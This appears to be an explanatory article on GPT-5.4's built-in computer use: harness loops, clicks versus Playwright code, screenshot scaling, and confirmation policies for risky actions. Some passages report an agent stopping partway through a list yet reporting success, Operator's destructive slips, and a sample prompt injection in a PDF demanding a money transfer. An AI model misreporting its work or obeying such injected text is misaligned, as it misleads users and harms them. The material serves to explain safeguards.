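# GPT-5.4's Built-in Computer Use and Its OSWorld-Verified Result

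## What did OpenAI announce in March 2026?

GPT-5.4 is a large language model that OpenAI released on 5 March 2026. OpenAI described it as its first general-purpose model with "native" computer use. Besides answering questions and writing code, it can operate a web browser or desktop program through the same windows, buttons and text fields that people use. It completed 75.0% of the everyday desktop tasks in the OSWorld-Verified test, compared with 47.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2. Human participants in the original OSWorld study completed 72.4%. OpenAI has since released stronger models. The latest is GPT-6.2 Astra, which *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) dates to 17 November 2026.

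### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It has no screen or mouse, so if it answers "click the blue button", another program has to do the clicking. Most people use these models in a chat window, but software developers use them through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and get answers back in a fixed format.

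That other program, the harness, captures the screen, sends the picture to the model, carries out the actions that the model returns and reports the result. OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, compares the harness to hands on the keyboard and mouse. A developer who builds on GPT-5.4 through the API also has to provide the computer. The same was true of the computer-use tool that OpenAI's rival Anthropic released in 2024, an arrangement that the programmer Willison (2024) summed up in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* as "You provide the computer". OpenAI advises using an isolated browser or a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), which limits the damage a mistake can do.

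Computer use means an AI model operating software through its user interface, either with mouse and keyboard actions or with code that drives the interface. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, acting, receiving the result and acting again until the task ends. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) uses "agent" more loosely, for any system that can "independently accomplish tasks on behalf of users". This includes agents that never operate a user interface, such as a customer-service agent that looks up an order and issues a refund entirely through the shop's APIs.

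Where an API exists, it is usually the better route, since a direct request is faster than a series of clicks and less likely to go wrong. But much software has no API, or none open to outsiders. This was much of the appeal of the first computer-use tool that OpenAI sold to developers, in March 2025. The automation company Luminai, an early customer, used it to process applications and enroll users for a large community service organization. OpenAI, which was promoting its own product, said Luminai had this working within days, after traditional robotic process automation (software that replays scripted steps) had struggled with the job for months. The difficulty is familiar, though, because fixed scripts tend to break when a form changes. A model that can interpret the new form has some chance of continuing.

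### Finding a button by position or by name

An agent must identify a button before pressing it, and there are two main ways to do this. Suppose the agent has to type "penguin" into a web page's search field, an example from a later version of OpenAI's guide.

In the visual approach, the harness sends the model a screenshot. The model returns a left click 405 pixels from the left edge and 157 from the top, followed by an action that types the word. The harness turns these into ordinary mouse and keyboard input. Neither the model nor the harness needs information about how the page is built, but the model does need accurate grounding, which means finding the exact screen position of the element an action should hit. A click slightly off target may do nothing or may press a neighboring button.

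The structural approach finds elements by their descriptions rather than their positions. A browser keeps a structured description of every page, the DOM (document object model), which lists the search field with its type and, on a well-made page, a label. Playwright, a library for controlling browsers with code, can look elements up in the DOM. For example, `page.get_by_label("Search").fill("penguin")` finds the field labeled "Search" and enters "penguin". Desktop programs have no DOM, but many supply an accessibility tree, a text description of the elements on the screen. It mainly serves assistive software, such as screen readers for blind people, but some developers also give it to agents, either with a screenshot or in place of one.

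Using coordinates works on anything that appears on a screen, including old programs that weren't designed to be operated by other software, but it depends entirely on how accurately the model reads the screen. Referring to page elements by name is exact, and it lets a short script fill in a hundred rows of a table without a hundred screenshots. However, it is only as reliable as the labels the page's developers supplied, and a drawing area or an interactive map may show up in the DOM as a single blank rectangle. OpenAI recommends letting the model write code for jobs that involve loops, conditions or inspection of the DOM, and says this can make longer jobs faster and cheaper.

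Some code still relies on screenshots. PyAutoGUI, another library that OpenAI suggests, moves the mouse to screen coordinates rather than finding elements by name, so a model that uses it needs the screenshot to know where to click. An agent can also combine the two approaches in one task, for example by filling in a form through the DOM and then taking a screenshot to check that the page looks right.

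### What came out on 5 March

OpenAI presented GPT-5.4 as a merger of its general models with its Codex coding models, which it had been developing somewhat separately. GPT-5.4 incorporated the programming ability of the latest Codex model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Other additions included computer use, better handling of spreadsheets, presentations and documents, and the capacity to work with up to a million tokens (word fragments) at once.

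OpenAI offered native computer use in the API and in Codex, its AI programming tool. ChatGPT subscribers got a version of the model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, on the same day, but OpenAI did not announce native computer use for ChatGPT, where a separate agent feature had existed since the previous summer. The March release was thus aimed mainly at software developers, who could choose how to connect the model to a machine and write rules for when it must ask before acting.

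According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4 is good at both clicking in response to screenshots and writing code for libraries like Playwright. In OpenAI's video demonstration of clicking, the model sends emails and adds an event to a calendar by clicking at coordinates in a browser. To demonstrate the coding approach, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 build a theme-park game from a single prompt and then use Playwright to play it in a browser over several rounds. The model placed and removed paths and rides, moved the camera, and checked that the guests queued and that the figures on the screen changed as they should.

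OpenAI selected these demonstrations, so they provide little evidence of how often the model succeeds. The game does show why a company would want programming and computer use in one model. Someone who writes a program normally runs it, notices what is wrong and goes back to the code. *Using GPT-5.4*, another OpenAI developer guide, describes this cycle as a "build-run-verify-fix loop". A model that can only write code needs someone else to test the program.

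### What "native" means

The word "native" appeared in headlines such as NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4 With Native Computer-Use Capabilities*. It makes sense mainly by contrast with what OpenAI had offered before. GPT-5.4 still needs a harness to operate a computer, like any other model.

OpenAI's first computer-use product was Operator, which it released on 23 January 2025 to American subscribers on its most expensive individual plan. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes it as an agent that uses its own browser to do chores for the user, such as ordering groceries or filling out forms. In July 2025 the company integrated Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent.

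Operator ran on a specialist model called Computer-Using Agent (CUA), which OpenAI built on GPT-4o, a general model of the time. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), CUA worked from the raw pixels of the screen and acted through a virtual mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report on the product, describes how OpenAI first trained CUA to read screens and click accurately, using examples with known answers. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, to teach it to reason about a task, correct its errors and cope with surprises.

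Developers got access to CUA on 11 March 2025, through the API and under a third name, computer-use-preview. OpenAI's *computer-use-preview*, the model's page in the developer documentation, lists it as a "specialized model" that can hold 8,192 tokens at a time and produce at most 1,024 in one answer. That output limit is too small for anything but a short program, and GPT-5.4 can hold about 120 times as many tokens at once. OpenAI also required developers using the older model to turn on automatic truncation, which drops part of a session once it outgrows the available space. An application that had to write software, analyze long documents and click through websites would in practice have needed computer-use-preview for the clicking and another model for the rest.

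Specialization had a second drawback. According to the system card, when Operator had to copy a long random string, such as a key, it almost always read the characters off the screen instead of copying and pasting them, and so got some wrong. It also made frequent mistakes when editing code in a text editor. Operator created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. The comparison is loose because OpenAI had adapted the tasks to a full desktop for Operator. Still, the company attributed such failures, many of which a couple of lines of code would have avoided, to Operator's reliance on visual input and a cursor.

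GPT-5.4's computer use is "native" in that OpenAI put the training for it into its main model, and extended that training from clicking to code. OpenAI has published less about this training than about CUA's, writing in its developer guide only that GPT-5.4 "includes new training for this kind of work". OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retired products, gives 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for the separate model, computer-use-preview, and lists a member of the ordinary GPT-5.6 family as the substitute.

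The "native computer use" label does not mark a sharp divide in ability. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI never described as having native computer use, completed nearly half of the OSWorld-Verified tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored within a point of GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI's claim to a first therefore depends on the words "general-purpose", because the change in March 2026 was that its main model could do this work without a specialist model.

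GPT-5.4 was the first general model with built-in computer use only among OpenAI's own releases, which is consistent with the company's wording ("we've released"). Anthropic had added computer use to a general model almost a year and a half earlier. Its *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced a public beta on 22 October 2024 in which developers could direct Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look at a screen, move a cursor, click and type. Anthropic sold the same model for programming and general use, and wrote that it was teaching Claude general computer skills instead of building a special tool for each task. The company called the feature experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone", warned that the model had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming, and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. Companies such as Replit and DoorDash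 were already trying it on jobs that took dozens, and sometimes hundreds, of steps.

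## How does GPT-5.4 operate a computer?

A developer can connect GPT-5.4 to a computer in three ways. The model can return mouse and keyboard actions through OpenAI's built-in `computer` tool, call automation software the developer already has, or write short programs that operate the interface. In each case, the harness carries out the model's requests.

### The built-in loop

Suppose a company wants GPT-5.4 to enter supplier invoices into a web form. The harness opens the form in a browser and sends OpenAI's API a request that describes the task in plain language and enables the `computer` tool. The model replies with a `computer_call`, a structured message that lists actions for the harness to perform. The first call often only requests a screenshot, because the model has no information yet about what is on the screen. The harness takes the screenshot and returns it in a `computer_call_output`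 with the same ID as the call.

The model's next call might contain a click on the "Invoice number" field and an action that types "1042". The harness performs the actions in order, then returns a new screenshot. The cycle continues until the model sends a response without a `computer_call`. That response contains either a final answer or a request for help, such as a question about an invoice that has no date.

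Each call arrives with the status "completed", which means only that the model has finished writing the call, according to the November 2026 version of OpenAI's guide. The harness still has to perform the actions. It can continue the conversation by including the previous response's ID, but this doesn't reopen a closed browser window or renew an expired login.

GPT-5.4 can write short progress notes before it calls a tool, and a harness that treats one of these as the final answer will stop too early. To prevent this, OpenAI recommends preserving the `phase` label, which marks a message as commentary or a final answer. OpenAI's later sample code also stops after 20 responses, in case the model never finishes. Since a final answer can be wrong, OpenAI advises developers to check the application itself, which here would mean looking up the invoices in the supplier portal.

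### Nine actions, sent in batches

The `computer` tool has nine action types. Five use the mouse: `move`, `click`, `double_click`, `drag` and `scroll`. Two use the keyboard: `type` enters text, and `keypress` presses keys such as Enter or combinations such as Ctrl+S. The other two, `wait` and `screenshot`, change nothing on the screen. A mouse action can also include keys to hold down, so the model can request a Ctrl+click to open a link in a new tab. The harness translates these actions into input for its own machine. It also has to translate key names, since the model may return `CTRL` where Playwright uses `Control`.

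The older tool for computer-use-preview, OpenAI's specialist model, allowed only one action per call. The new tool replaced that single `action` with a list, `actions[]`. NewReleases' *npm openai 6.26.0* (2026) shows the new tool arriving in OpenAI's JavaScript library on the day GPT-5.4 launched. Suppose the invoice form has four fields and a Save button. Filling it in and saving it takes nine actions: four clicks to select the fields, four rounds of typing and a click on Save. The older tool needed nine calls and nine new screenshots for this, while GPT-5.4 can put all nine actions into one call and receive one screenshot at the end.

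Most of the time saved is waiting time. For every call, the harness has to upload a screenshot and the model has to process it and reply, while the click takes a fraction of a second. OpenAI uses a related measure, the "tool yield", which counts how often a model stops to wait for results. A model that calls three tools at once and then three more at once has made six calls but only two yields. OpenAI considers yields a better indication of delay than the number of calls.

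Batching also has a drawback, because the model chooses every action before it receives a screenshot of the first result. It can safely batch the entries for four text fields that are already visible. A click that opens an unfamiliar menu should come last in the batch, since the model can't yet locate the menu's items. The harness may also have to interrupt a batch if one of its actions needs the user's approval.

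### Custom tools and generated code

Many companies already run automation programs built on Playwright, Selenium (an older library for controlling browsers) or VNC (a system for controlling a desktop remotely). A developer can keep such a program and describe its operations to the model as functions, each with a name and inputs. For the invoices, a function called `fill_field` might take a field's name and a value. The model calls the function, the program runs it, and the harness returns text, a picture or both. The program can look up the field in the DOM, so the model doesn't have to supply coordinates.

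OpenAI recommends this path to companies whose programs already keep logs, retry failed steps and block forbidden ones. It suggests trying both the old interface and the built-in tool on the company's own work, then comparing the number of turns, the time taken, how well the model recovers from an unexpected screen and how well it keeps to the rules. The old interface allows a narrower range of actions than the built-in tool. For example, the model can't drag unless someone has written a function for it. This restriction is a nuisance when a page changes, but it also limits the damage the model can do.

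In a code-execution harness, the model gets a function that accepts a whole script. The harness runs the script in an isolated browser or desktop and returns the script's printed output and any screenshots. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.4 explicitly for this arrangement, including switching between code and visual work. The browser should stay open from one script to the next. It also helps if variables persist, so the model can load the list of invoices once and refer to it later.

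Generated code needs stronger containment than individual clicks because one script can take many actions before anyone checks the result. In its current integration instructions, OpenAI tells developers to run such code in a disposable container or virtual machine, separate from the API credentials. It warns that limiting Python's global variables is not a security boundary. OpenAI's sample program prints each script and waits for a person to type "yes" before running it. This is a reasonable precaution for a demonstration, but having to approve hundreds of scripts by hand would defeat the purpose of automating them.

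### Entering 40 invoices by clicks and by code

The choice between clicks and code matters more as a job gets longer. Forty invoices at nine actions each require 360 actions, so an agent limited to one action per call would need at least 360 calls. GPT-5.4 would need about 40 if it batched the actions for each invoice. A 1440 × 900-pixel screenshot uses 1,566 tokens by the formula in a later version of OpenAI's image guide, so the screenshots would total about 564,000 tokens in the first case and 63,000 in the second, counting each screenshot once.

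With a code-execution harness, the model could write something like this:

```python
for row in invoices:
    page.get_by_label("Invoice number").fill(row["number"])
    page.get_by_label("Supplier").fill(row["supplier"])
    page.get_by_label("Date").fill(row["date"])
    page.get_by_label("Amount").fill(row["amount"])
    page.get_by_role("button", name="Save").click()
    page.get_by_text(f"Invoice {row['number']} saved").wait_for()
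```

The script repeats the six indented lines for every invoice. The first four fill in the fields, the fifth presses Save, and the last waits for the portal to confirm that the invoice is saved. Without that last line, the script might start on the next invoice while the portal was still saving the previous one. A cautious agent would look at the page, run the script on one invoice, check the result, run it on the other 39 and then check the portal's list. This would take about five exchanges with the model instead of 40.

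Code can also reduce copying errors. When GPT-5.4 uses clicks and keystrokes, it has to write out all 160 values in its `type` actions. A script can read them from a spreadsheet file, so they never pass through the model's output. The earlier Operator agent got long random strings wrong when it read them off the screen, and copying invoice numbers carries some of the same risk.

Clicks go wrong mainly because the model misjudges a position or the page moves after the screenshot, as when a cookie notice loads late and pushes the form down. In a batch, one bad click can spoil the actions after it. If a click meant for the "Date" field lands on "Supplier", the harness will type the date over the supplier's name. The next screenshot may reveal the mistake to the model, but by then the harness may have already clicked Save. One of OpenAI's newer samples partially guards against this by having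 the harness look up the button's current position just before each click and block the click if it would land anywhere else.

Long jobs present another difficulty. In its advice on GPT-5.4, OpenAI warns that the model sometimes stops partway through a list or misses items in a batch, and suggests telling it to keep a checklist and mark any item it can't complete as blocked. An agent entering invoices one by one could easily stop at number 37 and report success, whereas a loop in code goes through the whole list unless it hits an error.

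The script above needs a form with readable labels, and a redesign that renames "Amount" to "Total", for example, can break it. Even a small update can invalidate the short references that some tools assign to page elements. According to BrowserAct's *playwright*, a directory entry for another OpenAI browser tool, references such as "e15" are valid only until the next significant change to the DOM, after which the agent has to list the page's elements again.

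These failures are visible because Playwright normally stops with an error when it can't find a field. The harness can pass that error to the model, which may then try a screenshot. A script that runs without errors but enters the wrong data is worse. If the spreadsheet gives 3 April as "03/04" and the portal expects the month first, the loop will save 40 invoices dated 4 March within a minute or so. Trying one invoice first should catch this, if the model or a person compares the saved date with the original.

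For a single invoice on an unfamiliar site, clicking is simpler because the model doesn't have to study the page's structure first. Code is better for repetitive work on a page with good labels. In a desktop accounting program without a DOM, the model can write a PyAutoGUI loop that clicks at fixed coordinates. This saves turns, but every click depends on the window staying where it was.

### Screenshot size and click accuracy

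When GPT-5.4 works from images, its accuracy depends partly on their size. The API shrinks an image before the model processes it if the image exceeds a limit on total pixels or on its longest side. The developer chooses how much detail to keep, which determines both limits. The "original" setting, introduced with GPT-5.4, allows up to 10.24 million pixels in total and 6,000 on the longest side. The "high" setting allows up to 2.56 million in total and 2,048 on the longest side. OpenAI's developer guide *Images and vision* gives the total-pixel limits as 10,000 and 2,500 patches of 32 × 32 pixels.

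A 4K screen measures 3840 × 2160 pixels, or about 8.3 million, which is within the limit for the "original" setting. Its width exceeds the limit for "high", so the API shrinks the screenshot to 2048 × 1152. A button at (3000, 1500) on the real screen is then at (1600, 800) in the screenshot. The model gives coordinates for the screenshot it received, so the harness has to multiply them by 3840 ÷ 2048, or 1.875. Without this step, the click lands 1,400 pixels too far to the left and 700 too high.

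Multiplying fixes the position but can't bring back the detail. An icon 16 pixels wide on the 4K screen is only 8.5 pixels wide in the reduced picture, and an error of 4 pixels in the picture becomes 7.5 on the screen. Earlier OpenAI models lost more. Under the resizing rules in the June 2026 version of the image guide, the sizes work out as follows:

| Model and setting | Limits | 1920 × 1080 screen becomes | 3840 × 2160 screen becomes | Multiply 4K coordinates by |
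|---|---|---|---|---|
| computer-use-preview, "high" | 2,048 pixels a side, then 768 on the shortest side | 1365 × 768 | 1365 × 768 | 2.81 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, "high" | 1,536 patches, 2,048 pixels a side | 1649 × 928 | 1649 × 928 | 2.33 |
| GPT-5.4, "high" | 2,500 patches, 2,048 pixels a side | 1920 × 1080 | 2048 × 1152 | 1.875 |
| GPT-5.4, "original" | 10,000 patches, 6,000 pixels a side | 1920 × 1080 | 3840 × 2160 | 1 |

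The figures for GPT-5.2 are uncertain. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's guide gives that model a limit of 6,144 patches, four times as many, which would put it level with GPT-5.4's "high" setting on a 4K screen. The lower figure better fits the March launch announcement, in which OpenAI wrote that "high" now supported up to 2.56 million pixels. That sounds like an increase, but 6,144 patches would already have allowed 6.3 million. Under either figure, GPT-5.2 could not receive a 4K screenshot at full size.

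OpenAI reported "strong gains" in click accuracy from the two larger image settings in early tests with developers, but gave no numbers. It also raised its published OSWorld-Verified score for GPT-5.3-Codex by more than nine points after a run at full resolution. For computer use with GPT-5.4, OpenAI recommends "original" and advises against "high". GPT-5.4's automatic setting behaves like "high", so developers who don't change it get scaled-down screenshots from a 4K screen. On a 1920 × 1080 screen, "high" and "original" give the same result because the screenshot fits within both size limits.

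With the multiplier in the October guide, a 4K screenshot uses 9,792 tokens at full resolution ("original") and 2,765 at "high". At GPT-5.4's launch price of $2.50 per million input tokens, that is about 2.4 cents and 0.7 cents. Twenty-eight of the full-resolution screenshots in one request would exceed 272,000 tokens, the point at which OpenAI applies a different price. The older specialist model had a context window of only 8,192 tokens. A screenshot from either screen in the table used 839 tokens, so nine nearly filled the window, which helps explain why OpenAI required developers to turn on automatic truncation.

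Developers who want smaller screenshots can shrink them before sending them, and then they know exactly which factor to apply to the coordinates. OpenAI reports good results at 1440 × 900 and 1600 × 900. Since the developer supplies the computer, it may be easier to set the virtual screen to one of those sizes, so that the harness doesn't have to convert coordinates.

Errors of scale are not unique to GPT-5.4. *How are the computer use API coordinates calculated?*, a post on OpenAI's forum by a developer who signed as Emile, describes a case with the company's older preview tool. The tool returned a click at x = 968, beyond the right edge of the browser page, and Emile asked whether the coordinates needed further translation. The cause could have been a mismatch of scale or a mistake by the model. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* calls shrinking screenshots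 before sending them the "single highest impact optimization" for its own models.

### Playwright (Interactive)

OpenAI also released Playwright (Interactive), an experimental add-on for Codex that combines code and screenshots. It is a "skill", a set of written instructions that Codex can load for a particular kind of job. This skill is meant to let Codex test web pages, and desktop programs built with web technology, while it is still writing them. OpenAI used it for the theme-park game in its launch demonstration. skills.sh's *playwright-interactive* (2026), an entry in a directory of such add-ons, lists OpenAI's public repository as the skill's source and 5 March 2026 as the date it first appeared.

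The skill keeps one JavaScript session running, with the browser open inside it. After changing the program, Codex can reload the page and carry on instead of starting a new browser and navigating back to where it was. According to *playwright-interactive*, the skill's instruction file, Codex begins by listing what it has to check. The list covers what the user asked for, what Codex built and what it intends to say in its final report, and must include at least two unusual situations that might expose a weakness.

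Codex then tests the program twice. In the first round, it checks that the controls work by clicking and pressing keys as a user would. It may use code to inspect the page or set up a situation, but it can't count that as proof that a button works, since code can often change a page in ways that no user could. In the second round, it checks screenshots of the page for visual problems such as cut-off text and overlapping elements. A button can respond correctly to a script while another element completely covers it, so each round can catch faults that the other misses.

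The instruction file also addresses the scaling problem. On a Mac with a high-resolution display, a browser may save a screenshot with more pixels than the page's coordinate system uses, so a click at the position found in the screenshot would miss its target. The skill has Codex resize such screenshots to the page's coordinates before the model receives them.

OpenAI advises using isolated environments, but the early version of this skill worked only with Codex's protective sandbox turned off, a setting called `danger-full-access`. OpenAI described this as temporary, until it had finished making the JavaScript session and Playwright work inside the sandbox. A developer testing their own program is less likely to run into hostile web pages than an agent browsing the internet, but a faulty command could still affect the rest of the machine.

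### Changes in OpenAI's guide since March 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI's computer-use guide still listed the built-in loop first, then custom harnesses and then code execution, which OpenAI described as a better fit for some kinds of work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with computer use among its main features, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. By October, OpenAI had changed the order, recommending code execution for GPT-6 Astra and keeping the `computer` tool as an alternative.

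The newer examples give GPT-6 Astra either the function `exec_py`, which runs Python with PyAutoGUI on a desktop, or `exec_js`, which runs JavaScript with Playwright in a browser. According to the function's description, the model should take a screenshot before acting and check the screen again after a short group of actions. The model still works from screenshots, but it can run code with loops and conditions between them.

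OpenAI's recommendation applies to GPT-6 Astra, and the guide contains no figures comparing the two methods, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.4 also performs better with code. The 75.0% result doesn't show which method works better either, because OpenAI describes OSWorld-Verified as a test of computer use through screenshots and mouse and keyboard actions.

By late November OpenAI had added ready-made code for running the loop, so developers no longer had to write all of it themselves. `ComputerToolset` handles screenshots and clicks, and `BrowserToolset` reads page text and works with named controls. In OpenAI's first exercise, the model has to open a section of a made-up parcel page and report a locker number and pickup code. The harness permits only screenshots and a left click on one control, with at most six requests to the model. It then checks that the section is open rather than relying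 on the model's answer.

Developers no longer always have to provide the computer. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added computer use to its Agents API, a separate service in which agents work in a browser that OpenAI runs. The developer's application still handles sign-in and approves access to websites. GPT-6 Astra also accepts larger pictures. Its "original" setting allows up to 30,000 patches, or about 30.7 million pixels, and the API rejects anything larger instead of shrinking it. GPT-5.4's two larger settings have kept their March limits.

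## When does the model ask before acting, and who decides?

In the basic action loop, the harness carries out every action that GPT-5.4 returns, including a click on "Pay" or "Delete". A person normally gets to approve an action first only if the model recognizes that it needs permission and sends a question instead of the action. The written rules for when the model should ask are called its confirmation policy. OpenAI writes part of the policy, the application's developer can write another part, and the user answers the questions.

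### Operator's fixed rules

Operator, OpenAI's earlier agent, had one confirmation policy for all its users. To write it, OpenAI sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo them. Operator had to ask before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. It had to refuse a few kinds of task, such as banking transactions and stock trades.

Before adding these safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 tasks resembling those it expected from users. The model made 13 mistakes that would have caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight within minutes. In the other five, which were harder to undo or possibly severe, the model sent an email to the wrong person, ordered the wrong food, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and twice removed labels from a batch of emails. OpenAI estimated that safeguards, mainly confirmations,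 reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. On a separate set of 607 tasks covering 20 kinds of risky action, the finished version asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have.

Operator also had a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as email services, which paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. A separate monitor looked for prompt injection, which is text placed in a page, file or message to make the model follow someone other than its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* describes how the company built on these controls in July 2025, adding safeguards for a product that had more users and could also run commands in a terminal.

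### Rules that the model reads

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company trained GPT-5.4 to follow two sets of written rules on confirmation, instead of training a single confirmation policy into the model as it had before. One is OpenAI's platform policy for high-risk actions. The other is a policy that developers can put in the developer message, which contains their application's instructions to the model.

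GPT-5.4 learned to apply a policy that it receives as text, and OpenAI supplies its own policy this way in both ChatGPT and the API. A rule can therefore change as soon as someone edits the text, whereas changing a rule in a model that has learned one fixed policy means changing the model.

The two policies can conflict with each other or with the user's wishes. OpenAI settles such conflicts with a ranking it calls an instruction hierarchy, in which the platform's rules come first, the developer's instructions second and the user's requests third. If a developer requires approval for every payment, the user can't remove that requirement by writing "don't bother asking me", and a developer can't waive an approval that the platform policy requires. Text that the model finds in a web page or receives from a tool has no authority. The model learned this ranking in training, however, and can apply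 it wrongly.

OpenAI says it made the change partly because it can update the platform policy quickly when it finds a problem. With Operator, for example, after testers found new prompt injections in one session, OpenAI updated the separate monitor and raised its detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. OpenAI also wanted to let developers adapt the rules to their own products. The same design could let end users set their own policies, such as stricter ones in some areas, but OpenAI did not offer this at launch. Users could still approve or refuse particular actions, within the rules that OpenAI and the developer had set.

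Developers have different needs, so a single fixed policy on when the model asks would not suit them all. An agent that enters 40 invoices into a practice copy of a supplier's portal has no reason to ask about any of them. On the real portal, the same clicks submit 40 documents in the company's name, and the company may want someone to check them first.

The system card doesn't list the actions that OpenAI's platform policy covers, so a developer can't tell from it exactly how much they are free to change. OpenAI's developer guide has much more detailed rules, but they are recommendations and sample text for developers to adapt.

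### Three levels of permission

OpenAI recommends that the user take over from the agent for a few actions. These include getting past a barrier, such as a paywall or a browser's warning about an insecure connection, and completing the final step of a password change.

The agent must get approval for a longer list of actions just before it takes them, even if the user mentioned them in the original request. These include deleting data, confirming a financial transaction, changing who can access an account and installing newly downloaded software. The agent also needs fresh approval to send a message or submit a form on the user's behalf, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors) or to take any action concerning the user's medical care.

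For other actions, permission in the original request can be enough. The agent may log in to a site the user asked it to visit, pass an age check, upload a file or rename one if the user has clearly allowed it. It may also send sensitive data if the user approved that particular use of the data. If the request is unclear, the agent should ask just before it acts.

The agent must always ask the user again before unsubscribing from notifications, but it may not have to before uploading a file, even though a leaked confidential file can do far more damage than a missed notification. A separate rule on sensitive data partly closes this gap by requiring specific consent before the agent uploads such data anywhere that changes who can access it.

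OpenAI also advises developers to have the agent do as much safe work as it can and ask immediately before the risky step. At that point, the agent can show the user the actual price, recipient or list of files to approve. The question should explain the action, its risk and how the agent will use any data. It can cover several actions if they are all clear and about to happen. For the invoices, the agent could list all 40 in one question instead of asking about each separately.

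The agent must ask earlier when sensitive data is involved, before typing it into a web form, because OpenAI counts typing the data as sending it. This is sensible, since a web page can transmit text as someone types it, before anyone presses "Submit". Sensitive data includes contact details, passwords, one-time codes and medical information. The agent must not guess any of these, and when it asks for permission it should state what it will share, with whom and why.

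Under OpenAI's sample instructions, only the user's own words count as permission. Content from websites, emails, calendar invitations and chats doesn't count, nor do PDFs the user uploads or text the user pastes from elsewhere. The user may not have read all of this material, and an attacker may have written some of it. If a PDF tells agents to transfer money to a new account, the agent should report the instruction to the user rather than follow it, however urgent it sounds.

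OpenAI says pasted text is never permission "by itself", which leaves open how far a user's instruction to follow that text counts as permission. For example, an employee might paste in a manager's email asking for an old folder to be deleted and tell the agent to "do what this says". The agent would still have to ask in this case, because deleting data always needs fresh approval.

### Booking a venue under two policies

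Suppose an events company builds a booking agent on GPT-5.4, and a customer writes: "Book the Garden Room for 12 June. Log in to my account, give the venue my name and phone number, upload our insurance certificate and pay the $500 deposit."

Under a strict policy, the developer message requires new approval for each of these steps, regardless of what the customer has already written. Under a lenient policy, the customer's request counts as approval for everything it names, including a payment of up to $500. Both policies are hypothetical, but the second column of the table follows OpenAI's guide.

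| Step | OpenAI's recommendation | Strict policy | Lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in | The request is enough | Ask first | Go ahead |
| Enter name and phone number | The request is enough, because it names the data and the recipient | Ask before typing | Go ahead |
| Upload the certificate | The request is enough | Ask first | Go ahead |
| Submit the booking and pay | Ask immediately before the final click | Ask immediately before the final click | Go ahead, unless the platform policy requires approval |

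Under the strict policy, the agent stops to ask the customer four questions, three of them about things the customer has just requested. Someone who has approved three obvious steps may approve the fourth without reading it. Under OpenAI's recommendation, the agent asks once, when the customer has the most to lose. If the agent has selected 12 July by mistake, a question that includes the date and price lets the customer catch the error. Under the lenient policy, the customer might not notice it until they see the receipt.

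Even a lenient policy limits what the agent can do on its own. If the venue has raised the deposit to $650, which is more than the developer allowed, the agent should ask. If the login page requires a one-time code from the customer's phone, the agent has to request it. OpenAI recommends that the agent hand over control if the browser shows a certificate warning.

It is less clear whether the model would ask before making the $500 payment itself. OpenAI lists financial transactions among the actions that always need approval at the time, and tests them separately from general confirmations. This suggests the platform policy covers at least some payments. If it covers this one, the model should ask even under the lenient policy.

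### How often does GPT-5.4 ask when it should?

OpenAI wrote a new version of its test of confirmations during computer use for the GPT-5.4 card and also ran it on earlier models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 both scored 1.00 for financial transactions, 1.00 for high-stakes communication and 0.94 for general confirmations. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.99, 0.99 and 0.91. The new training therefore brought no measured improvement over GPT-5.2, but it made the rules adjustable without lowering the scores.

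OpenAI did not publish the number of test cases or the exact scoring rule. If the score measures only how often a model asks when it should, a model could score well by asking constantly. The results can't be compared directly with Operator's 92%, which came from an older test.

A long job may require the model to decide many times whether to ask before acting. If a score of 0.94 means a 94% chance of deciding correctly each time, and the decisions are independent, the chance of getting ten decisions right is 0.94^10, or about 0.54. With GPT-5.3-Codex's score of 0.91, it would be about 0.39.

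This calculation is only an illustration. The model may get ten similar decisions all right or all wrong, and the test cases may be harder than ordinary work. Failing to ask also doesn't always cause harm, since the agent may have been about to do what the user wanted. But a high score on single decisions is a poor reason to leave an agent unsupervised on a long job with many risky steps.

OpenAI repeated the three confirmation tests for its next two releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) came out in April and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in July, when its main model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The table also includes tests of how well the models protect a user's files. A dash means OpenAI did not report the same test for that model.

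| Test (higher is better) | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation: financial transactions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Confirmation: high-stakes communication | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Confirmation: general | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Avoiding destructive actions | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 | – |
| Long runs: user's work preserved | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.57 | – |
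| Long runs: agent's own changes perfectly reversed | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.52 | – |

The confirmation scores hardly changed between March and July, even though the models became more capable in other ways. Without the number of cases, it's impossible to know whether differences of one or two points mean anything.

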